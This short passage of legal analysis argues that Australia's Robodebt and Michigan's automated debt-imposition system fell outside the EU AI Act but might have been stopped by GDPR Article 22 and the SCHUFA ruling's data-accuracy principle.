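Robodebt and Michigan's system would have fallen outside the AI Act, but Article 22 might have stopped them. Both agencies imposed debts that no official had decided, so each would have needed a law that authorised this and gave people a way to contest the result. Even that might not have been enough, because the Court held in SCHUFA that national laws can't override the GDPR's basic principles, including the requirement that personal data be accurate. A record showing that someone earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when they had no work is inaccurate even if a law authorises the system that produced it.
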